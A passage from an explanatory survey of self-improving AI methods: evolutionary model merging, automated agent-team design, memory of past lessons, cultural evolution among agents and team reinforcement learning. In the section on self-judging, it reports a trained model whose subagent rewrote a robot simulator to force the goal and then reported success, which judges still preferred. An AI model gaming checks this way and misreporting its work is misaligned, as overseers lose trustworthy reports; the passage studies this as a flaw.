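| Japanese model | 9.6% |
| Better mathematics model | 30.0% |
| Merge with standard settings | 35.2% |
| Best result from fine-tuning one model | 43.2% |
| Evolved merge | 52.0% |
| Evolved merge, plus evolved layer order | 55.2% |

The fine-tuned models had trained on the same 1,069 questions. The evolved merge also scored higher than its Japanese parent on general Japanese tests (70.5 to 66.1), while most of the fine-tuned models lost some of their general ability. For the last row, a second search arranged layers from the merged model and the Japanese model in a new order. This added a gain of eight questions, which could be chance.

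Merging avoids training, but testing a thousand candidate merges on 1,069 questions each still requires more than a million answers. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that Bayesian optimisation, which uses past scores to predict which settings to try next, gives similar quality with far fewer evaluations. This works best when the only choice is how strongly to mix the models. *Model Merging* (2026) identifies repeated evaluation as the main computational burden of evolutionary merging and proposes ways to reduce it sharply.

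Another problem with repeatedly merging a search's own results is that the population becomes more uniform. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) introduced M2N2, a method that makes models compete in a way that preserves different strengths. In a test on recognising numbers, starting from untrained networks, an ordinary genetic algorithm improved faster at first with mixing of parents than without it, but settled on a worse solution because its population had become too similar. M2N2 also mixed parents but reached the highest accuracy. Weakening the competition made M2N2 settle earlier and on worse solutions. Sorting networks into a grid of niches also preserved variety, but it reserved places for networks that did poorly.

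### What the methods need, and how much they add

All of these methods start with a trained model, and each needs something more from outside:

| Method | Needs from outside | How variety is lost | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | A Python interpreter | New tasks may repeat old ones | Showing the proposer its earlier tasks |
| R-Zero | A subject with definite answers | Questions test the same skills again | Separate models for the two roles |
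| SPIRAL | Game rules | Training suits one fixed opponent | An opponent that also improves |
| Digital Red Queen | A simulator and a first program | Winners behave more alike | A grid of niches |
| Multiagent fine-tuning | Questions without answers | One model's answers grow similar | Separate training data for each model |
| Evolutionary merging | Several trained models and scored questions | Mixing makes candidates alike | Competition that protects different strengths |

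Feedback from an interpreter or a set of game rules does not get worse as the model changes. This allows longer training, but only on tasks that the interpreter or rules can check. Majority votes cover more subjects, but they depend on the model being trained.

The size of the gains also depends on the starting model. *Absolute Zero*, *R-Zero* and most of the SPIRAL experiments used raw models, which have learned to continue text but have little or no training in following instructions. In SPIRAL, the three raw models gained 8.0 to 10.5 points, while two models with further training gained only 2.0 and 1.4. In *Absolute Zero*, the general 7-billion-parameter model reached 46.8, but the developer's instruction-trained version of the same model already scored 46.7, so self-made exercises mostly replaced ordinary training for that model. The coding version reached 50.4, which is better evidence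 that such exercises can add something beyond ordinary training.

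## Automatic search for team designs

In multiagent fine-tuning, people decided in advance that three copies of a model would answer and three would criticise. An automatic search can look for such a plan instead. It must determine which agents the team needs, what each one does and which agents read which outputs.

### A team as a graph

Researchers often describe a team as a graph. Each node is an agent, which *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) defines by its base model, prompt and tools. An edge from one node to another means the second agent receives the first one's output. In *Maestro* (2025), an edge can also reformat the output, for instance by putting it into a template.

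Suppose a bug-fixing team has a finder that locates the faulty code, a fixer that writes a patch and a checker that runs the tests. One edge leads from the finder to the fixer and another from the fixer to the checker. A search could make any of these edits:

- rewrite an agent's prompt, or change its model or tools
- add a node, such as a second fixer that works separately
- remove the finder and let the fixer locate the fault
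- add an edge from the checker back to the fixer, so that a failed test leads to another attempt
- change what an edge carries, for example only the failing test instead of the full log

Three agents have six possible edges, counting both directions, so they can form 2^6 = 64 graphs even if the prompts stay the same. Ten agents have 90 possible edges and can form about 10^27 graphs.

### Four search methods

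Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), searched a very large space, since a design could be any Python function that takes a question and returns an answer. A fixed meta-agent wrote the designs:

1. It read an archive of earlier designs and their scores, which began with hand-designed methods such as debate.
2. It described a new idea, wrote the code and checked twice that the idea was new.
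3. The software scored the design on practice questions. If the code failed, the meta-agent had up to five chances to repair it.
4. The design joined the archive with its score.

The search ran for 25 to 30 rounds. GPT-4 wrote the designs and the weaker GPT-3.5 ran them, so these test scores are now history:

| Subject | Best hand-designed method | Prompt optimisation | ADAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
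| Mathematics | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| General knowledge | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| Science | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The gains in the bottom two rows are small enough to be chance.

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) tested whether the archive helped. On the same four subjects, the best starting design averaged 49.0. A meta-agent shown every earlier design reached 52.2, one shown only the starting designs reached 55.9, and one shown the seven best designs so far reached 55.2. Hiding the new designs from the meta-agent worked at least as well as showing them all. These are averages of only three runs, but they agree with the good results of independent sampling in program search.

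Many designs in a search over free-form code are broken or pointless. *AFlow* (2024) narrows the search with operators, which are ready-made steps such as reviewing an answer or merging several. *A^2Flow* (2025) credits these operators with speeding up the search. According to the survey *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), the set of operators often matters as much as the search algorithm.

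AFlow searches a tree of complete workflows, in which each branch is an edit. In each round, it picks a promising workflow, has a language model edit its code and prompts, runs the result on practice questions and records whether the edit helped. The record helps the model avoid repeating failed edits. AFlow can also restart from a blank template in any round. *FlowScout* (2026) uses the same kind of search for agents with tools, where a wrong tool call might lead to a new node or a better prompt for filling in the tool's inputs.

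*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that one AFlow search of up to 20 rounds cost about $44. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* reran AFlow with GPT-4o mini answering the questions. The resulting workflows beat the best of four hand-designed methods on five of six benchmarks, by 0.9 to 5.5 points.

GPTSwarm, also from 2024, learns the edges with reinforcement learning. *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* (2026) sets out the mathematics of this approach. Each possible edge has a probability *p*. The search draws *M* graphs at random, runs each team and makes the edges of the better teams more likely. If it stores the log-odds of an edge, the update is proportional to

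(1/*M*) Σ *uᵢ*(*aᵢ* − *p*),

where *uᵢ* is the score of team *i*, and *aᵢ* is 1 if that team has the edge and 0 if not. Suppose *p* is 0.5, two teams with the edge score 0.8 and 0.6, and two without it score 0.5 and 0.3. The sum comes to 0.3 and the update to 0.075, so the edge becomes more likely. The other edges also vary between these teams, so one update is noisy, and each costs *M* full team runs.

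*Multi-Agent Design* (2025) found that GPTSwarm was better at removing connections between agents in a fully connected team, which makes the team cheaper to run, than at raising the team's score. The paper's own method, which also optimises prompts, beat GPTSwarm by 8% on mathematics and 6% on coding.

According to *CB-Orchestrator* (2026), MaAS (2025) learns a probability distribution over team designs rather than a single best design, and can draw a different team for each question. An easy question might get one agent and a hard one a debate, so the system doesn't spend computation on extra agents for easy questions. *OOPMAS* (2026) also adapts the team to the question, by generating new agents and a new workflow each time. Choosing a design for each question helps only if different designs solve different questions, but El and colleagues found that the designs from an ADAS-style search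 mostly succeeded on the same ones.

### What the better designs have in common

AFlow returns only its best workflow, which gives little idea of why that workflow is good. Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, ran 1,701 AFlow searches on logic puzzles and kept the failures too. This gave them 28,568 working designs at a total cost of about $4,450. GPT-5.4 proposed the edits and two smaller models solved the puzzles. Cadet and colleagues then looked for features that predicted a high score and checked them on searches they had set aside:

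| Feature of the workflow | Median difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Begins with separate attempts that one agent merges | −4.5 points |
| Agents take turns adding to a shared document | +13.5 points |
| Prompts are longer than usual | +11.8 points |
| Prompts have more slots for the puzzle and earlier outputs | +5.9 points |

The size of the prompt effects supports the finding in *Multi-Agent Design* that wording can matter as much as the graph. But the figures do not prove that these features cause the gains, because the optimiser chose which workflows got long prompts and may have given them to designs that were already better in other ways. Workflows with a shared document also cost about twice as much to run as debates. The comparison covers at most 13 of the 26 puzzles, because scores on the rest were too hard to predict.

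### A model trained on its own teamwork

All of these searches leave the base model unchanged. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) also train the model on the work of the teams it designs. One open model, Qwen3.6-27B, carries out the tasks, judges the results and proposes new workflows. GPT-5.5 wrote the tasks, which are 12 research projects in finance, pharmacy and robotics that each require code, results and a report. Lee and colleagues kept three of the projects out of training.

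A workflow here is text placed after the task in the prompt. It specifies each subagent's role and instructions, the order in which the orchestrator calls the subagents, and what each must report. One workflow for predicting share prices has seven agents, including an auditor, and has the orchestrator return failed work up to three times.

A full cycle has five steps:

1. The model runs a workflow and compares the result with the best one so far for that task. The better workflow stays.
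2. It uses its written comparison to propose the next workflow, and the search continues.
3. It runs the best workflow for each task 18 times and ranks the results by comparing them in pairs.
4. Lee and colleagues fine-tune the model on the top 15 runs, including the work of both the orchestrator and the subagents. They first delete the workflow from the orchestrator's prompt, so that the model learns to organise a team without instructions.
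5. The trained model takes over all three jobs for the next cycle.

The search is a small evolutionary process that keeps one workflow per task. The first cycle produced 119 training runs from eight tasks, because no workflow for the ninth beat its starting point. Fine-tuning took 19 hours on six H100 GPUs, not counting the search.

After two cycles, the model scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per output token on four research benchmarks, with no workflow in its prompt. The scores themselves changed less evenly:

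| Benchmark | Original | One cycle | Two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLR-Bench (research papers, out of 10) | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench (research projects, out of 1) | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| DSBench (data modelling, out of 1) | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |

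On DSBench, the score rose by only 2%, so most of the gain per token came from shorter output. On MLR-Bench and AstaBench, the model improved mainly by finishing more often. It delivered 50 of 60 papers on MLR-Bench, up from 31, and a missing paper scores zero. The papers it delivered averaged 2.88, slightly below the original model's 3.07. None of the MLR-Bench runs used a subagent, so teamwork during the test cannot explain the improvement there. Scores on the two coding benchmarks fell slightly.

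GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which took no part in the search, compared the trained and original models on the three held-out projects. After one cycle, the trained model won 53.9% of the verdicts, but it won clearly on only one of the three projects. After two cycles, it won 69.9% of the verdicts.

Much of the change seems to be that the model learned to form a team by default, which it could already do on request. Without being told to, the original model used subagents in 1 of 110 runs, the first trained model in 48 and the second in 87. When Lee and colleagues told the original and first trained models to organise a team, the original did so every time. The first trained model's share of the verdicts over 11 projects was then 53.5%, compared with 62.4% without the instruction.

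Training also improved the model's designs. When the original model ran its own workflows and those designed by the first trained model, the trained model's workflows won 64% of the comparisons. This is close to a swap test of two improvers, but the trained model had also run and judged the work during its own search, so better feedback may explain part of the difference.

### Team records or single-agent records?

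Lee and colleagues expected team records to be better training material, because they split a long project into short assignments. They trained further copies of the original model on different sets of runs and measured how often each beat the original:

| Training runs | Number of runs | Training tokens | Wins on five projects | Wins on the one unseen project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 17 | 1.8 million | 44.0% | 36.7% |
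| Team | 17 | 3.6 million | 56.0% | 39.0% |
| Single agent | 78 | 9.1 million | 59.0% | 48.3% |
| Single agent | 290 | 42.0 million | 64.0% | – |
| Team | 119 | 28.8 million | 68.3% | 48.3% |

The model trained on 119 team runs beat the one trained on 290 single-agent runs by four points, with about a third fewer tokens. But it was trained on eight projects, while the single-agent models were trained on four. The token counts also leave out the tokens used to produce the runs. On the unseen project, it did no better than the model trained on 78 single-agent runs.

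The team runs were also better to begin with. Outside judges preferred them in 85% of comparisons, and the team runs used 2.4 times as many tokens on average. The trained model may therefore have benefited from the quality of its examples rather than their team structure. The team run also won 80% of the verdicts in the ten comparisons between runs of similar length, but ten pairs are too few to separate the two explanations.

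### When the judge is the model in training

A model that ranks its own work could train itself to repeat its mistakes, as R-Zero's solver did when it learned from wrong majority answers. The early results here are better. The original model agreed with the outside judges 73% of the time, and the trained models agreed 91% and 93%, although the training included no examples of judging. But these projects stayed the same, whereas R-Zero's questions became harder each round, and two cycles may be too few for a decline to appear.

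Lee and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5 as the judge. Good workflows appeared sooner when GPT-5.5 also took over proposing them than when it only judged, so weak proposals seem to have slowed the search more than weak judgement did.

Agreement with other models is still a poor substitute for a correct result. In one run of the robotics test, the simulated robot failed to push an object and to work a lever. The trained model had a subagent rewrite the simulator to move things directly towards the goal, and the subagent then reported success. The outside judges preferred this run to the original model's in five of six verdicts. If such a run won the ranking during training, the next model would learn from it.

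The judge's verdicts can also depend on luck. In two successive rounds, the search ran the same workflow with the same random seed. One run won all six verdicts against the original model, and the other got stuck in a loop and lost all six.

### Do the designs transfer?

Hu and colleagues tested their three best mathematics designs on other tasks without further search. On a different set of mathematics problems, the top design scored 69.5%, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed method. In reading, the three designs scored 70.4 to 71.9, which was above the best hand-designed method's 65.8 but well below the 79.4 scored by a design found by searching on reading tasks. In general knowledge, the three designs brought no clear gain.

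They also moved three designs found with GPT-3.5 to other models, using visual puzzles from a benchmark called ARC:

| Base model | Best hand-designed method | The three searched designs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.0% | 12.7% to 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku | 6.3% | 5.0% to 9.7% |
| GPT-4 | 23.0% | 30.0% to 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 39.3% | 38.7% to 48.3% |

The first row overstates how good the designs are, because Hu and colleagues chose them by their GPT-3.5 scores on these same questions. With Claude Sonnet, the strongest model, two of the three did no better than a simple method in which the model criticises and revises its own answer. The third still led by nine points. But Claude Sonnet with plain step-by-step reasoning scored 25.3%, almost twice the best design's score with GPT-3.5.

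With newer models, a good workflow can still make up for a weaker base model on some tasks. In experiments by Cadet and colleagues, workflows of small models averaged 84.9% on a stacking puzzle, while the stronger GPT-5.4 scored 46.7% alone. However, GPT-5.4 had only one attempt, while the workflows could make up to 20 model calls.

### Can one agent follow the same plan?

If every agent in a team uses the same base model, one agent can play all the roles in turn within a single conversation. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* tested this with GPT-4o mini on AFlow's designs and on those of OneFlow, a similar search in which a second model revises each design to make it cheaper. Averaged over six benchmarks, with running costs added up, the results were:

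| Method | Average score | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| AFlow design, separate agents | 78.9 | $6.28 |
| AFlow design, one agent | 77.7 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow design, separate agents | 79.0 | $2.14 |
| OneFlow design, one agent | 79.4 | $1.71 |

A single direct answer averaged 72.9, so the plans were useful, but splitting the roles between separate agents added little. The single agent costs less because it can reuse the computation for text it has already read, though the dollar savings are estimates that assume perfect reuse. One agent cannot imitate a team of different models in this way, but a mixed team that AFlow designed beat the best single-model workflow on only two of the six benchmarks, by less than half a point.

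Whether a team design helps may depend on the task. In *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026), a single agent with the same compute beat a model-designed team on questions about long documents (48.0% to 40.5%) and financial documents (38.0% to 33.0%). The team won 51.6% to 12.3% on a version of the long-document set that the paper's own system had made harder, but those questions were built to need a workflow, which favours the team.

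A better design must also repay the cost of finding it. Let *C* be the cost of the search, *c* the cost per question and *a* the accuracy. The new design costs less per correct answer only after

*C* / (*c*_old × *a*_new/*a*_old − *c*_new)

questions. Suppose a $20 search raises accuracy from 60% to 70% and the cost per question from 1 cent to 1.1 cents. It pays off after 30,000 questions. At 1.2 cents per question, it never does. El and colleagues found a break-even point of about 15,000 questions for reading and for general knowledge. In mathematics, their best designs raised accuracy by more than 13 points but cost so much more to run that no number of questions would repay the search.

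## Teams that learn from records of past work

A search for team designs keeps the winning workflow, but much of what the agents learned about the tasks disappears when each run ends. Agents can save that knowledge by writing down what worked. A later step condenses the text, and other agents read it before their next task. The self-rewriting agents in the group method shared such records to improve their code. The systems below improve only the text and leave the weights and code unchanged.

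### One lesson, from writing to reuse

Suppose a bug-fixing agent loses an hour to date tests that fail at random, and finally discovers that it has to set the time zone first. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a memory that would handle this lesson in five steps:

1. The agent's log records what it did and thought during the repair.
2. A model reads the log and judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing a correct answer.
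3. A model condenses the log into a few short items. Each has a title ("Set the time zone before running date tests"), a one-sentence description and the reasoning behind it. A failed attempt produces a warning instead.
4. The software adds the items to the memory.
5. When a new task arrives, the software finds the most similar past tasks and puts their items into the agent's instructions.

The next agent with a date fault can then set the time zone immediately, and its own log goes through the same steps. Each step can fail. The judge may mistake a lucky pass for a repair, or the summary may omit that the lesson applies to only one project. The search may miss the lesson if the new report mentions a wrong invoice but no dates.

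### Skill libraries and shared memories

Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, stored its skills as short programs. Once a program worked, the agent could run it again or build it into a longer one. Programs are easy to test, but later systems mostly store text, which can record the many lessons that are hard to write as code, such as when to distrust a search result.

Ouyang and colleagues tested their memory on nearly 700 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use websites such as a shop and a forum. They left out its map tasks because of problems with the website. These are the success rates with three base models:

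| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Logs of past attempts | 42.1% | 47.7% | 42.6% |
| Workflows from successful attempts | 44.1% | 47.6% | 40.8% |
| ReasoningBank | 48.8% | 53.9% | 46.3% |
| ReasoningBank, five attempts per task | 51.8% | 56.3% | 48.8% |

Condensed lessons helped much more than the logs they came from. They also reduced the steps that the agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash needed per task from 9.7 to 8.3. In the bottom row, the system compares several attempts at the same task to see what separates good ones from bad. This adds 2.4 to 3.0 points but requires many more attempts. In all these tests, a single agent learned from its own earlier tasks. Other agents could read the same items, but the experiment does not measure how much they would gain.

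In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue for longer and more detailed records. Their system, ACE, keeps a "playbook" of separate entries, each holding a strategy, a fact about the subject or a common mistake. Every entry has counters for how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. One model call attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third writes new entries, which ordinary code then adds to the playbook. The same model does all three jobs, so the lessons do not come from a stronger model.

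ACE beat other ways of improving an agent's instructions by an average of 10.6% on AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps such as email, and by 8.6% on financial tasks. It could learn without being given the correct answers, using feedback from running its code. With the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, it matched the average score of the GPT-4.1 agent at the top of AppWorld's public ranking.

*Agent KB* (2025) pools experience from different fields so that an agent can use strategies from tasks unlike its own. It does not yet update these strategies based on their results, which the paper leaves to future work.

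### Lessons about teamwork

A team can also keep lessons about how its members should work together. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, had teams of three models learn such lessons from a few practice problems. Each lesson is a "strategy" that divides the conversation into phases and sets who takes part in each one, how many rounds they talk, what they should do, and whether everyone gets a summary afterwards. It can also give members lasting roles. A strategy does not divide the problem itself into parts, so the same one can be used on any problem.

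The mathematics team consisted of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Pappu and colleagues chose older models because stronger ones already score close to the maximum on several of the tests. The team learned from 15 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

1. The three members answered a problem separately, debated for two rounds and voted.
2. o3-mini read the transcript and the result, then proposed up to three changed strategies. The team tried them, and this step ran six times per problem.
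3. Another copy of o3-mini rejected strategies that contained answers or facts from the problem.
4. A strategy that solved its own problem then had to face five others.
5. The software kept ten strategies that complemented each other on the practice problems.

This allows up to 15 × 6 × 3 = 270 candidate strategies. A second team, made up of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1, learned in the same way from 25 graduate-level science problems. One of its lessons came from a discussion in which the team had lost a well-supported claim. Gemini proposed adding a final auditor, a member who looks for such claims in the first answers and makes the others respond to them. With this strategy, the team solved the problem that had prompted it and all five others. The strategy targets the weakness in the earlier exam experiment, where teams discarded correct answers from one of their members.

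For a new problem, the team runs all ten strategies. Each produces an answer with a short written argument, and one member picks the answer with the best argument. The mathematics strategies, unchanged, gave these scores on competition problems and a physics test:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2026 | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest member | 64.4 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 26.3 | 71.1 | 48.8 |
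| Starting strategy | 73.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 24.2 | 72.8 | 54.1 |
| Three copies of o3-mini, learned strategies | 66.7 | 46.7 | 60.0 | 36.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |
| One agent in all roles, matched compute | 74.0 | 43.3 | 68.5 | 39.4 | 68.4 | 58.7 |
| Perfect choice among independent answers | 73.3 | 51.1 | 57.8 | 36.4 | 76.6 | 59.0 |
| Mixed team, learned strategies | 84.7 | 60.8 | 71.2 | 39.4 | 77.2 | 66.7 |

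The team scored higher than it would have by always choosing the best of its members' separate answers, which few teams do. On one problem from HMMT, another competition, all three members were wrong at first. The answer required the number of divisors of 2⁴ × 3³ × 5² × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 × 19 × 23, which is found by adding 1 to each exponent and multiplying the results. o3-mini found this product but counted five primes with exponent 1 instead of six, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2⁵ = 1,920. DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, Claude checked it, and the team answered 3,840.

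The average is weaker evidence that discussion was necessary, because the perfect choice was among only three answers, one per member. The ten strategies contain 68 discussion turns, besides the first solutions and final write-ups. A perfect choice among dozens of separate answers would probably also exceed 59.0%.

The comparison with one agent in all the roles is fairer, because that agent used about as much compute as the team. The team scored 8.0 points higher on average, but only 2.7 points higher on AIME 2026, which is less than one problem out of 30, and no higher on HMMT. Three copies of o3-mini did worse than the single agent, so most of the team's advantage seems to come from combining different models.

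It is also hard to say how much of the gain came from learning. The learned strategies beat the starting strategy by 12.6 points, but the team using them had ten runs and a judge, while the starting strategy ran once per problem and ended in a vote.

### When a team can recognise a correct answer

The science team gained less. On three tests of knowledge and logic it averaged 72.8%, compared with 65.9% for its strongest member and 72.1% for a single agent playing all the roles. At least one of the team's ten answers was right on 87.9% of the problems, so it often found the correct answer but chose a different one.

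Pappu and colleagues therefore measured how easily models can recognise correct reasoning. They gave ten other models one correct and one wrong argument by the team on the same problem, and asked them to pick the correct one. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Benchmark | Correct argument picked | Gain over strongest member |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 0.687 | 29.0 points |
| AIME 2025 | 0.559 | 20.8 |
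| AIME 2024 | 0.550 | 20.3 |
| BBEH (logic) | 0.537 | 10.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 0.534 | 7.3 |
| HMMT 2026 | 0.519 | 13.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 0.517 | 2.7 |
| Physics | 0.423 | 6.1 |

The two columns put the benchmarks in nearly the same order. If *d* is the difference between a benchmark's two ranks, the squared differences add up to 8, and the rank correlation is

1 − (6 × 8)/(8 × 63) ≈ 0.90.

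The explanation is plausible, since a good argument can change a discussion only if the others recognize it as good. But most of the scores are close to what guessing would give, perhaps because the judges were small or old models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The top three benchmarks are also from three years of the same competition. Among the other five, the correlation is only 0.60, which could easily be due to chance. Pappu and colleagues suggest a better test: make the arguments easier to check and see whether the team then gains more.

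### Strategies passed between generations

When new agents replace old ones, the old agents' written strategies can serve as a kind of culture. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied this with a donor game in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents each start with 10 units. In every round, half of them decide how much to give to a partner, who receives twice that amount. Pairs never meet again, so generosity benefits a donor only if others notice it. Donors therefore see what their partner gave in the previous round and a little about earlier gifts in the chain of donations.

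After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, write their own versions and join the next game. The experiment runs for ten generations. If every agent always gave everything, the average would reach 30,720 units.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became clearly more cooperative, and only in three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two, so a small initial difference may decide the outcome. Gemini 1.5 Flash became slightly more cooperative, though its cooperation sometimes crashed. GPT-4o became less cooperative in every run. One of its first-generation strategies started by giving 20%, and one from the tenth generation started by giving 6%.

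Vallinder and Hughes also let donors punish a partner by spending units to take units away from them. This option helped Claude, which used it in 0.06% of encounters, and hurt Gemini, which used it in 14.29%. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested 11 newer models in a different game and found a similar pattern, with contributions falling furthest in the groups that spent the most on punishment.

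The donor game cannot show that selection caused the changes, because Claude may write a more generous strategy each time it revises one, regardless of which agents survive. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a control for this. Twenty agents with different instructions solved arithmetic problems, and rewritten copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those of agents that went bankrupt. When the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the control, where agents were removed and copied at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The rise in the control could be chance, since there were only ten runs, but rewriting alone may explain about half of the improvement.

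Newer studies of cooperation have used different games as well as different models. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used the prisoner's dilemma and found GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of four models, whereas OpenAI's model had come last in the donor game. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who copy the choices of those who earn more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone earned little. Neither study had new agents read and revise earlier agents' advice, so the original result still needs a direct replication.

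Knowledge about a task can also build up over generations. In *Language and Experience* (2025), players of simple video games left messages for their successors, and scores rose over ten generations in every game that the first generation had not already mastered. Two games had setbacks. In one, a message could describe only one of two good strategies, which kept later players from trying the other. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world of agents, culture accumulated only where agents could reuse and extend stored works, and not through messages alone.

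### What gets lost in summaries

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measures how much knowledge is lost when agents hand it over. Liu built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules, such as a machine with two dials, two buttons and four lamps. An agent has to discover the goal and can earn up to five marks per life. Agents that read the designer's 300-character note nearly always succeed, so a short note can hold everything they need.

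Liu compared two setups. In one, a single agent played eight lives and remembered them all. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one life each, and each agent left a 300-character note for the next. All six models learned less in the chain, where eight agents achieved about as much as the single agent did in two and a half to four lives.

To find the cause, Liu varied what the agents could read. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's average marks in the last four lives, on the ten worlds where it lost most:

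| What the player has | Average marks |
|---|---|
| A note written from the last note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, written from all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| The full record of earlier lives | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all earlier lives | 4.24 |

Changing the agent did not lower the score. Letting the writer of each note read the full record recovered 1.82 (70%) of the 2.59 marks lost in the chain. Liu picked these worlds for their large losses, so the result for all 56 worlds is a better guide. Across those, the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost.

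Some rules become clear only after several lives. If an early player sees a lamp blink but doesn't know that it matters, it leaves the blink out of its notes, and the next player can't compare it with what happens later. Giving players better instructions for writing notes, such as asking them to list confirmed and open points, barely helped. Notes of 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, probably because they had room for unexplained observations.

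A long record can also lose most of its contents in a single rewrite. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier memory system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model rewrote all its notes after every task. After 60 steps the notes held 18,282 tokens, and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of an agent with no notes. ACE avoids such collapses by changing individual entries and leaving the rest as they are.

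### Wrong lessons and growing memories

A memory can also preserve mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents tend to follow stored experience closely, so an error in one record leads to similar errors in later tasks. Suppose the lesson about date tests is to use London time everywhere. This works in projects that use London time, so the judge counts those repairs as successes, and their logs then produce more items with the same advice.

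Deleting the first faulty item may not stop this. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle of "error reproduction", in which a wrong rule shapes new attempts and the system derives the rule again from those attempts. In Liu's chains, mistakes were a smaller problem than omissions, and wrong statements covered only 6% of the facts in GPT-6.1 Sol's later notes. However, the next note repeated a wrong statement 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time.

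One remedy is to be selective about which records to add and which to delete. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* tested rules for this, and the rules raised the performance of three agents by an average of 10 percentage points. ACE's counters serve a similar purpose, though they depend on the agent noticing which entry misled it.

Deletion also limits how much agents have to read. An agent that reads an 18,000-token playbook at each of ten steps processes an extra 180,000 tokens per task, although software can reuse much of the computation for text that stays the same. ACE merges entries that repeat each other. ReasoningBank keeps the prompt short by retrieving only a few items, but it never removes old ones, so its search has to choose among a growing number of similar items.

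Wang and colleagues propose storing only the logs and their outcomes, and writing fresh guidance for each new task. This resembles Liu's remedy of going back to the full record. It is also consistent with the WebArena results, where raw logs were of little direct use to the agent, since in this design a model condenses the logs first. In their tests, this design had the highest success rate on held-out tasks and the lowest average cost of model calls, even though it writes new guidance every time.

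## Training the members of a team together

Developers can train teamwork into a model's weights instead of giving the team written strategies. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that such training would replace hand-written team plans. At the time, Anthropic's research system had fixed roles, such as a subagent for citations, and its prompt specified how many agents to start. Several groups have since trained models to make these choices. The main difficulty is that the team gets one score, and it isn't obvious which member earned it.

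### How a team learns from one score

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times and gets a score, called the reward, for each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on the advantage, which compares an attempt with the others at the same task. In GRPO and similar methods, the advantage is

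*A* = (*r* − μ)/σ,

where *r* is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose a team of a finder, a fixer and a checker makes four attempts at fixing the same bug and scores 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −1. With a shared reward, every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, regardless of which member wrote it. If the checker ran no tests in a successful attempt and only wrote "looks good", those words get the same +1 as the fixer's patch. If the finder located the bug correctly in a failed attempt, its work still gets −1.

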